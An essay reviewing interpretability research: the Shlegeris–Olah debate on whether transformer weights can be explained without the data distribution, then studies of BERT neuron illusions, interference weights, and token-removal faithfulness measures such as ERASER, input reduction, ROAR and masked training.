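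Elhage and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, but did not develop the point. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. According to Shlegeris, participants in a Redwood research programme found that skip-trigrams and word pairs described a trained one-layer model "somewhat but not excellently".

Shlegeris also argued, more importantly here, that weights cannot be read without the data distribution. Head 1's entries for C look like a skip-trigram, "C … Q → T". But the head does nothing on BCQ, so the pattern holds in only half of the strings that contain C. If the same network processed only strings beginning with B, the pattern would never have any effect, although every number in the table would be the same. An entry's effect depends on which other tokens occur with it, and therefore on the text. He gave a more realistic, though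 hypothetical, example of a head that raises the probability of related nouns in news articles. In Python code, the head might attend to the language's keywords and so add nothing. Someone reading its noun entries one at a time would miss this.

The weights are still a complete description of the model, because the formula for $z_c$ is exact and gives the output for any input without any knowledge of the training text. The training text becomes necessary for a description shorter than the formula, such as a list of skip-trigrams that can each be understood on its own.

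### Olah's case for a global account

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors at the AI company Anthropic, liked the example and said he had not realised that skip-trigrams could interact in this way. He said they compete, and compared them to proteins. A protein has some tendency to bind to each of several others, and a strong binder can block a weak one. It is still valid to describe proteins by their binding strengths, as long as the reader remembers that they compete.

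On the broader question, Olah agreed that data are useful, just as it helps to watch a program run while working out its code. But he ultimately wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike their training text. An explanation that covers only familiar inputs may fail on those, which worried him much more than gaps in a global explanation. Similarly, a table of binding strengths can predict what happens in an unfamiliar mixture of proteins, while a list of which proteins block which others in practice may not.

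Shlegeris's own toy model supports him. A natural summary of its behaviour is that head 1 handles strings beginning with A and head 2 handles strings beginning with B. This is shorter than the table and correct on all four strings, but it fails on ABCQ, which never occurs in the language. If the summary were right, head 1 should respond to C and raise T. In fact, as the table shows, head 1 attends to B, head 2 attends to A, and neither adds anything, so the heads leave T and F level. Training did nothing to settle this case, and only the weights show what the model will do.

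Olah also had an example from his own work. Early in Anthropic's history, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he quickly found patterns and the beginnings of an explanation. The explanation no longer held when he went back to the full training distribution, because the components he had identified also did other things, which were often their main function. He called this a very casual investigation and published no measurements with it, so it is weak evidence about how often narrow studies mislead. It is still a good example of how they can, because his explanation was incomplete and also gave a wrong idea of what the components were for.

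Olah proposed to combine the approaches by using a global account and then "bind" it to a distribution. If you know every binding strength and which proteins occur together, you can work out which proteins will block which. In the toy model, the global account is the table, and the distribution contains only strings that begin with A or B and include just one of the two. Together these imply the summary about first letters. Someone who derives the summary this way knows what condition it depends on, and therefore not to trust it on ABCQ. Olah accepted that some judgements need a distribution from the start. "Keep … in bay" is as real a pattern in the weights as "keep … in mind", and we can call it a bug only by comparing it with real text.

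Shlegeris replied that Anthropic's own results might depend on the choice of data. Elhage and colleagues had studied two-layer models and found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Shlegeris suggested that these heads also do other things, so the published mechanism describes what they do on one kind of text. Olah disagreed moderately, because he had looked informally at many random passages and the heads seemed mainly to copy. *Some common confusion about induction heads* gives some support to Shlegeris's doubt, since the heads use many more paths than the published mechanism includes, and the function of the extra paths is unknown. It also describes the usual test for induction heads, which uses repeated sequences of random tokens that are far out of distribution. The test is good for checking whether a head can copy, because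 random tokens offer few other clues, but it can't show how much of what the head does on ordinary text is copying.

Another Redwood researcher questioned the value of studying narrow tasks in large models, such as the popular example of indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After skimming between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought this task was marginal for the model, and that training a small model on it and studying that might be just as informative. Olah said he might even prefer the small model. Large models seem to use superposition, packing many computations into the same components, and a narrow dataset may leave most of those computations inactive and unnoticed. For a small model trained only on the task, the narrow dataset is the training distribution.

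So both sides distrusted explanations based on a small part of a large model's training data. They still disagree, mostly about what an explanation is for. It makes sense to rely on the distribution and ignore combinations that never occur when explaining what a model does in use. But those combinations matter most for predicting what it will do on unfamiliar inputs, and a shorter explanation that leaves them out misses what Olah was looking for.

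### A BERT unit with several apparent meanings

Olah referred to "interpretability illusion" problems, a phrase from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which had already shown that narrow datasets can mislead researchers about what a neuron encodes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections and recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces to represent each sentence. They treated each number's position as a neuron and guessed what it encodes by looking at the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection.

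Neuron 221's top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear but different meaning, even though the model was the same throughout, with no fine-tuning.

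Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked at each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random sample. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random samples. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the 768-dimensional space showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 cases, so a clear pattern in a top-ten list is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

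Part of the explanation is that the four collections occupy largely separate regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier can tell them apart. The highest-scoring sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region for each collection. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences near one another, so a top-ten list tends to have a common theme whatever the direction means. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten values of a neuron between two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection scored below every top sentence from the other. A researcher with only the lower-scoring collection would mistake its top sentences for the neuron's strongest responses.

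The evidence for the role of local similarity is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the distances among top sentences matched the distances to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, directions with a pattern averaged 0.026 and those without averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but such low scores hardly justify their conclusion that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry.

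Some directions have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences from four collections into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs in any single collection but for only 1.9% in all four, so most trends that look convincing in one collection do not hold in all of them. Chance would produce a steady trend in one collection about once in 60 cases, and in four independent collections about once in 13 million, so the 1.9% includes real regularities.

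All the sentences were ordinary. BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of novels, the same sources as two of the four datasets. The illusion can therefore arise on ordinary inputs if the researcher's sample covers only a small part of what the model learned. Linear probes that fail on new data raise a related problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended more varied data as a remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice by drawing prompts from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections. For each neuron, the prompts that activated it most strongly came from at least two parts of the Pile. The study also considered only neurons associated with predicting one particular token, since such a neuron's role is less likely to change with context. Two parts are better than a single dataset but still few, and the paper acknowledges that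 the illusion could still occur. It also examined the neurons only near their highest activations, so they might do something else at moderate ones.

### Separating useful weights from interference

If the data are needed to decide which weights matter, one can try to use them to measure how much each weight matters. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features meant to be easier to interpret, then multiplied out the matrices to get about 331 million "virtual weights", one for every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

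The direct table from current token to next token has $4{,}096^2\approx16.8$ million entries, but the model computes it by passing each token through a vector of 256 numbers. About 2.1 million parameters therefore determine all the entries, so training cannot set most of them independently. Training that improves the entries for common token pairs also changes entries for pairs that never occur. Turner and colleagues use "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

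The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The model still predicts "E" correctly. Its direct path, attention and MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all three score "E" fairly high, and "E" has the highest total.

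To identify such weights, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over training text $\mathcal D$:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to the next-token scores, and the variance is taken under the model's probabilities $p$. If a weight adds $w$ to the score of a single token with probability $q$, the expression inside the average, including the factor of one half, is $\tfrac12w^2q(1-q)$. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million gives 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% gives 0.08, about 18,000 times as much. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss from removing the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

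On these measures, the "utions" weight is harmful, but about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked those weights by effectiveness, "utions" fell down the list and plausible capitalised endings rose to the top. The size of a weight did not reliably show whether it was useful. The largest weights were useful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for one that responds to French word endings, they connected the feature to Arabic script.

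Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle range were a mixture of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness, so a better way of ranking them probably wouldn't make the account much shorter. Turner and colleagues suspect that they need a different set of features. They note that even with different features, researchers would have to deal with competition through softmax, the problem in Shlegeris's four strings.

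These results support Shlegeris's claim that the raw weights do not show which connections matter. They also come close to what Olah meant by binding a global account to a distribution, because the full set of virtual weights describes the network, and averaging over training text selects the weights that matter on that text. But Turner and colleagues tested the reduced model only on held-out text from the same corpus, which cannot show how it behaves on unusual inputs. The "utions" weight does little on ordinary text because other paths outweigh it, but on a strange enough string they might not, and the weight could then determine the prediction. Removing it is reasonable when the goal is to explain the model in normal use, but a prediction about unfamiliar inputs would have to include it.

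## Removing words from a text classifier's input

To explain a single prediction, researchers more often remove words from the input than prune the network's weights. They then check how the output changes. If a classifier gives a film review a 95% chance of being positive, but only 40% once the word "superb" is removed, then "superb" presumably mattered. But the classifier learned from complete reviews, so the drop could come from losing "superb" in particular or from the review no longer being complete.

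### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, turned the idea into two scores. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicts for the full input $x$, and let $f_{\hat y}$ be the probability it gives that class. An explanation selects a set of tokens $r$. If $R(x,A)$ is the input after someone has removed the tokens in $A$, the scores are

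$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}\big(R(x,r)\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}\big(R(x,x\setminus r)\big)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction drops when the selected tokens are removed. It should be high, because the model should be less confident without the evidence. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the selected tokens are kept, and it should be low, because those tokens should support the prediction by themselves. Many methods rank all the tokens instead of selecting a few, so DeYoung and colleagues also took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a ranking and averaged the scores.

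Both formulas depend on the replacement operator $R$, which someone has to choose. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the tokens and joined the remaining text. As an invented example, suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to "positive" for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and the explanation selects "superb". If that probability falls to 30% when the word is deleted, 50% when it is replaced with a mask token, and 80% when it is replaced with "fine", comprehensiveness is 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1 for the same model and explanation.

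The scores still help separate faithfulness from what looks right to people. LIME runs a model on many randomly reduced copies of an input and fits a linear formula to the results. On film reviews, a classifier's attention weights agreed more closely than LIME's scores with the passages human readers had marked. But removing LIME's top tokens lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's top tokens and 0.058 for random tokens.

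Some of the other results look odd. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154, meaning the classifier was more confident when given only fragments of the passage than when given all of it. The classifier was poor, and I would not conclude much from a single number, but a similar effect had already appeared in much better models.

### Questions reduced to one word

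Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the words that seemed not to matter. They defined the importance of word $i$ as the fall in confidence when it goes:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f_y(x)-f_y(x_{-i})$$

In practice, they estimated each word's importance from the gradient. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recomputes the scores and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on.

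In one example, the model uses a passage about Nikola Tesla to correctly answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cuts the question down to "did", the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in all three models they tested. One answered questions about passages (SQuAD), one answered questions about images, and one classified whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). A version of the procedure that searched for the shortest possible result left an average of 2.3 words in the questions and 1.5 in the SNLI sentences. People's score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32 when they saw the reduced versions. When they chose between a reduced question and one with random words removed, they picked the reduced one only slightly more than half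 the time.

In one reduction path, the passage gives the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" "Broncos" is removed first. The question then no longer identifies a team, but the model's confidence stays near 0.9 for several more steps. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training raises the probability of the right answer on complete questions, and no term in the loss penalizes confidence when the question makes no sense. They found much the same behaviour in versions of the model saved early in training, so overfitting late in the run can't be the whole cause.

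Their remedy was to add such a term. They generated reduced versions of the training examples and fine-tuned the model to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f_y(x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\big(f(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ runs over the reduced inputs, $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Accuracy on full inputs hardly moved. The Tesla question now reduced to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52, and the average reduced passage question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Training for uncertainty on *randomly* shortened inputs gave no such improvement. The fragments that a search finds are evidently different from the ones chance produces, which matters for every remedy below.

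### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to distinguish the effect of losing information from the effect of an unfamiliar input. The method, which was applied to images, replaces the supposedly most important pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. Because these networks are trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that those pixels contained useful information.

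In the baseline experiment, a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on unmodified images gets 76.68% of ImageNet test images right. Its accuracy falls to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each image are replaced, but networks trained on images altered this way reach 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network loses reflect information that a new network could not recover from the remaining pixels. The other 63 come from the original network's inability to handle such images.

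By this standard, several popular attribution methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. The benchmark takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. They also acknowledge a more basic problem, that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the explanation.

I think their own toy example shows how much this matters. They generated data with 16 features,

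$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label records whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is zero except in the first four features. Only those four contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones at the top, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which makes the bad ranking look good. With retraining, it held until all twelve were gone. They conclude that ROAR gives the right verdict.

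It depends on the question. The term $d\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share, and it is typically about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model fitted to all the features can use the twelve uninformative ones to estimate this noise and subtract it. If $\epsilon$ is independent noise in each feature, the least-squares weights are roughly proportional to

$$a-\frac{a\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

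which is generally not zero for the twelve. The original model therefore did rely on them, and it got worse without them because it could no longer cancel the noise. The retrained model learned to cancel it with the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly finds that the task can be done without the twelve, but someone who wanted to know what the original model was using would come away with the wrong answer.

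ROAR has other weaknesses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it consistently gives better scores to blurry attributions. If the choice of what to remove depends on the correct label, the retrained network can also learn to predict the label from the pattern of removals.

### What a prediction on a mask token means

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) is the fullest treatment of the problem for text. Hase and colleagues agree with Hooker and colleagues that OOD inputs spoil explanations, but disagree about why. Hooker and colleagues had said that, without retraining, you can't tell whether accuracy falls because of the distribution shift or because of the missing information. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model there are no separate causes to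 distinguish, because replacing the tokens caused the change in output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

This seems right to me as far as it goes. A trained network is a fixed function, so its output on a strange input is as much a fact about it as any other output. If there is a problem with using that output in an explanation, it must be in how people interpret the explanation.

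Hase and colleagues argue that when people hear that a word was "important" to a prediction, they expect to learn what the model has come to treat as evidence. The answer should therefore depend on the training data but not on the random initial weights. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, if it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

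Their example is a BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, you replace the word with the mask token. Every word then has the same reduced input, a lone mask token, and comprehensiveness is always

$$f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(\text{mask})$$

The mask token is not in the dictionary, so the fine-tuning data contain nothing about the second term, the probability that the mask token alone is negative. Suppose two training runs with different random seeds both give "dreadful" a 95% chance of being negative, but one gives the mask token alone 90% and the other 20%. The word's importance is 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, even though both have learned the same thing about "dreadful".

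The loss bound for rare contexts explains this. The training loss barely constrains the model in such contexts, so the starting weights and training settings matter more. Hase and colleagues count the designer's choices as part of the model's prior.

The random seed probably doesn't explain all of a model's behaviour on reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes to a second model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time, where chance would be about a third. Two models with different designs and starting weights would be unlikely to agree so often if their responses to fragments were arbitrary. Both had learned from SNLI, which is known for sentences whose wording gives away the label even without the other sentence of the pair. Fragments made of real words can therefore still trigger what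 a model learned in training. A mask token that never appears in fine-tuning is a clearer case of an off-distribution input, though BERT was exposed to mask tokens in pretraining, when about 15% of tokens were masked.

### Five ways to take out a word

Hase and colleagues then measured how badly different operators disturb a model. They fine-tuned BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, a similar model with a better training recipe, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Each combination had ten random seeds. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of five ways:

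- Attention mask: the tokens stay in place, but no attention head can read from them.
- Mask token: the mask token takes their place.
- Slice out: they disappear and the text closes up, as in *ERASER*.
- Zero vector: their embeddings become all zeros.
- Marginalise: another language model fills the gaps several times, and the classifier's predictions are averaged.

The attention mask and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best operator ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points of accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token (BERT on SST-2). Deletion, the operator in the original definitions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask (RoBERTa on SST-2).

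Marginalising is the only one of the five operators that gives the classifier complete sentences, yet it regularly scored more than 10 points below the best one. The comparison was unfair, though. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each input and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Because marginalising is slow, they used only one set for it and took no vote. With 80% of the tokens removed, any given word survives in at least one of ten random versions with probability $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$, so the other operators' votes drew on most of the sentence, while marginalising's single prediction drew on a fifth of it. These details are in an appendix, and a reader of the main results would probably conclude that marginalising had failed. I don't think the experiment can show whether it did.

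Accuracy is also an indirect measure of how OOD an input is, because it falls both when the input becomes strange and when evidence disappears. Hase and colleagues remove the same tokens with every operator except marginalising, so that the loss of evidence is roughly equal and the differences in accuracy reflect strangeness. This is a sensible design, but the match is not perfect. Deletion, for instance, also hides where the gaps were, which the mask token does not. A model can also be accurate on inputs far from its training data because it generalises well, or inaccurate on ordinary inputs because the task is hard. The ranking shows which operator these models tolerate best, but it doesn't measure how improbable each kind of input is.

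### Training on reduced inputs

Hase and colleagues' solution is to put reduced inputs into the training data. For every example in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They call this counterfactual training. Keyon Vafa and colleagues independently proposed an equivalent method the same year.

What should a model learn from this? Suppose $s$ is the part of a text left visible by a random removal. The average loss is lowest if the model's prediction is

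$$f_y(s)=p(y\mid s)$$

the share of training examples showing $s$ that have the label $y$. With everything hidden, the ideal prediction is just the frequency of each class. With "superb" showing, it is the proportion of reviews that are positive when "superb" is one of the visible words. This gives sufficiency a clear meaning that it lacked before, namely how much confidence the visible words leave unexplained. It also removes an apparent conflict with Feng and colleagues, who trained for uncertainty on fragments instead of the original label. If "did" tells you nothing about the answer, then training on the original answers should also end in uncertainty.

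The new training improved robustness by up to 22.9 points of accuracy, though Hase and colleagues tested this only for BERT on SNLI. They left out marginalising because it was too slow to use in training, and the differences between the remaining operators almost vanished. On full inputs, the new training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest drop was about 1.5 points, on a dataset of clinical trial reports, and there was no drop on one dataset.

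The explanation scores also changed. The table shows them for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points of probability. Random search tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best one. Taylor search uses gradients to estimate which swap will improve the score. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, runs ten searches in parallel and keeps a change only if it improves the score.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training (lower is better) | Sufficiency, trained on reduced inputs | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, trained on reduced inputs |
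|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Taylor search | 6.91 | 28.00 | 73.20 | 66.76 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

An SNLI example has about 24 tokens, so keeping 5% to 50% of them leaves between 2 and 13. With ordinary training, random search finds fragments of this size on which the model is, on average, 1.54 points *more* confident than on the whole text. Input reduction showed the same effect in an older model. After training on reduced inputs, the model is 15.38 points less confident on the best fragments that random search finds than on the whole text. Hase and colleagues warn against concluding from these scores that the ordinary model is easier to explain, and I agree. When a model behaves erratically on fragments, a search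 is more likely to find one that happens to make it very confident.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how the classifier was trained. Taylor search beats LIME on sufficiency by 13 points in the ordinary model, but the two score about the same in the other model. So a benchmark that uses an ordinary classifier may partly measure how well each method finds inputs that the classifier handles badly.

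The size of the effect varies a lot. On the other datasets, the sufficiency of random search changed by at most about 4 points, and on the yes/no questions it improved slightly after the new training. Comprehensiveness dropped on every dataset, by as much as 24 points on the yes/no questions. For short SST-2 sentences, Hase and colleagues could check every possible selection, and the best achievable sufficiency went from −0.91 to 2.68, so an incomplete search can't explain that shift.

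I found little direct evidence in these results that the new training reduced the influence of the random seed, which was the original complaint. The published confidence intervals reflect both the choice of seed and the choice of test examples. For random search, they became narrower for comprehensiveness on all six datasets but wider for sufficiency on five of the six. The results are also averages over hundreds of examples, while the argument was about individual explanations. A better test would take one sentence and one set of removed words, and measure how much the prediction varies across the ten seeds before and after the new training. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the influence of the seed is gone.

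### Is it still the same model?

Hase and colleagues object that ROAR can only judge large sets of explanations at once. Another method, EVAL-X, trains a separate model for evaluation, and they object that its results may not hold for the model that does the task. Their own method can judge a single explanation. It also avoids the problem of a separate model if the developer puts the newly trained model into use, because the same weights then do the task and process the test inputs. But if a classifier is already in use and somebody wants to know why it rejected a particular application, training another one doesn't help. A model that has learned from reduced inputs is a different model, as Hase and colleagues point out in their reply to Hooker and colleagues.

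Similar accuracy doesn't show that two models work alike. On SNLI, the ordinary and the newly trained model are right 85.84% and 85.08% of the time. If they made their mistakes on different examples, they could disagree on 29% of the test set. They probably disagree on far fewer, but Hase and colleagues report accuracies and not agreement. (Two ordinary models with different seeds disagree sometimes too, so the fair comparison would be with that.)

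Even if a developer is happy to use the new model, its responses to fragments may not show how it processes whole sentences. Training rewards good predictions on both full texts and fragments, but it doesn't require the network to produce them in the same way. The network could in principle detect that most of its input is missing and switch to a separate set of word associations that it doesn't use on complete text. Its responses to fragments would still be stable and sensible. No accuracy figure can rule out such a switch, though I have no evidence that BERT does this, and sharing weights probably makes it unlikely in an extreme form.

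All of these models are small (BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters). Unlike BERT, most current chat models have no mask token, so the ranking of the five operators doesn't carry over to them.

### Later work with masking in training

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the approach to every degree of masking. In each batch, they left half the examples intact. For the others, they picked a masking rate from 0% to 100% and masked that share of tokens at random. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, they found no overall loss of accuracy on full texts. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger version of the model sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks.

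Masking every token also avoids the problem with accuracy as a measure. Only the length of the text is left, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that. Loss of information can't explain this, because guessing the most common class needs no information from the text.

For partial masking, Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test that checks whether the network's activations on a test text are unusually extreme compared with those on randomly masked validation texts. Because attribution methods don't choose words at random, they ran the test separately for each method, on texts masked in the order it recommends. When the model had been trained with masking, these texts consistently passed, except on a few datasets at 100% masking, where they suspect a problem with the test rather than the model.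 They acknowledge that passing is only weak evidence, because the test can detect a difference but can't prove that there is none. The test also starts from individual activation values and pools the results, so it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

With these models, the methods that mask tokens scored as the most faithful overall. On SST-2, masking one word at a time scored 51.6 and integrated gradients scored 31.8, where zero is no better than random. On one of the reasoning tasks, both scored about 40. The SST-2 gap is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because this test, like those used for the variants of integrated gradients, favours methods that mask. Madsen and colleagues also cannot show that their training made the explanations more faithful, because that would require a comparison with ordinary models, for which they argue the test is invalid.

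*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier on inputs with up to a fixed share of their elements removed at random, and never removes more than that share in the evaluation. This keeps the amount of removal within what the model has seen. But you then can't cut a text down to a few words, as sufficiency requires, unless the share is close to 100%.

Researchers have since applied the idea to much larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It learns by restoring masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. The company says that including masking in pretraining from the start makes removed tokens in-distribution "by construction". The model scores within roughly 10% of the average of similar-sized open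 models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. So, at least at this size, a model can be trained with masks throughout and still be reasonably capable.

The phrase "by construction" is slightly too strong, because it is true of random masks but not necessarily of masks chosen by a search. A text of 20 tokens has 184,756 versions with exactly half the tokens masked, and random masking makes them all equally likely. A model could respond absurdly to a hundred of them with almost no effect on its training loss. An explanation method that searches for the fragment with the highest confidence favors such versions, so it may find them far more often than training did.

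## One explanation judged by deletion and by replacement

Training on reduced inputs changes the model being explained. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed words in two ways, without retraining their models, and checked whether both led to the same judgment of an explanation. They argue that faithfulness itself depends on the replacement operator used to measure it.

### Signal retained and win rate

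Their measure is a rescaled form of sufficiency. Let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, and let $x_o^r$ be the text after operator $o$ has removed all the others. The normalised score retention is

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r)=\frac{s(x_o^r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. For an instruction-tuned model, the empty input is the usual prompt with nothing where the text should be. A value of 1 means that the selected words preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty input.

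Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model scores as 0.78 positive. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, and the empty input scores 0.50, so the two words retain $0.22/0.28=0.79$ of the signal. The second operator, retrieval infill, replaces the other words with tokens sampled from other examples in the dataset, after a blacklist removes tokens that give away the label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61, and the two words retain 0.39 of the signal.

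Neither number means much without a comparison, because any two words might retain that much. The method therefore draws 50 random sets of the same size and applies the same operator to each. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. In the example, it is 92% under deletion and 68% under replacement, which Basu and Chakraborty label "faithful" and "weakly faithful". But their own scale counts anything above 60% as faithful, so both should be labeled "faithful". The example can only illustrate the method, because five words form just ten pairs, one of which is the explanation itself.

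The empty input doesn't affect the win rate as long as $s(x)$ is above $s(\varnothing)$, because it shifts and rescales every set's score equally. If the model is less confident with the text than without it, the denominator is negative, which turns every win into a loss.

### Seven models and four tasks

The main experiments used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, 500 examples per dataset and the top 20% of tokens. The datasets contain short film-review sentences (SST-2), full-length reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations) and news articles labelled by topic (AG News). The table gives attention's win rates in percent, with deletion first and replacement second.

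| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
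| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

In 5 of the 28 comparisons, switching operators moves the win rate across 55%, the minimum that Basu and Chakraborty accept as positive evidence. But the median difference between operators is only about 3 points, and the confidence intervals they report extend roughly 2 to 6 points either way, so many of these differences could be noise.

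Three gaps are larger than 20 points. The largest is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention scores 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under replacement, while gradient attribution scores 83.7% and 83.4%. Someone choosing between the two methods would see almost no difference under deletion but would clearly prefer gradient attribution under replacement.

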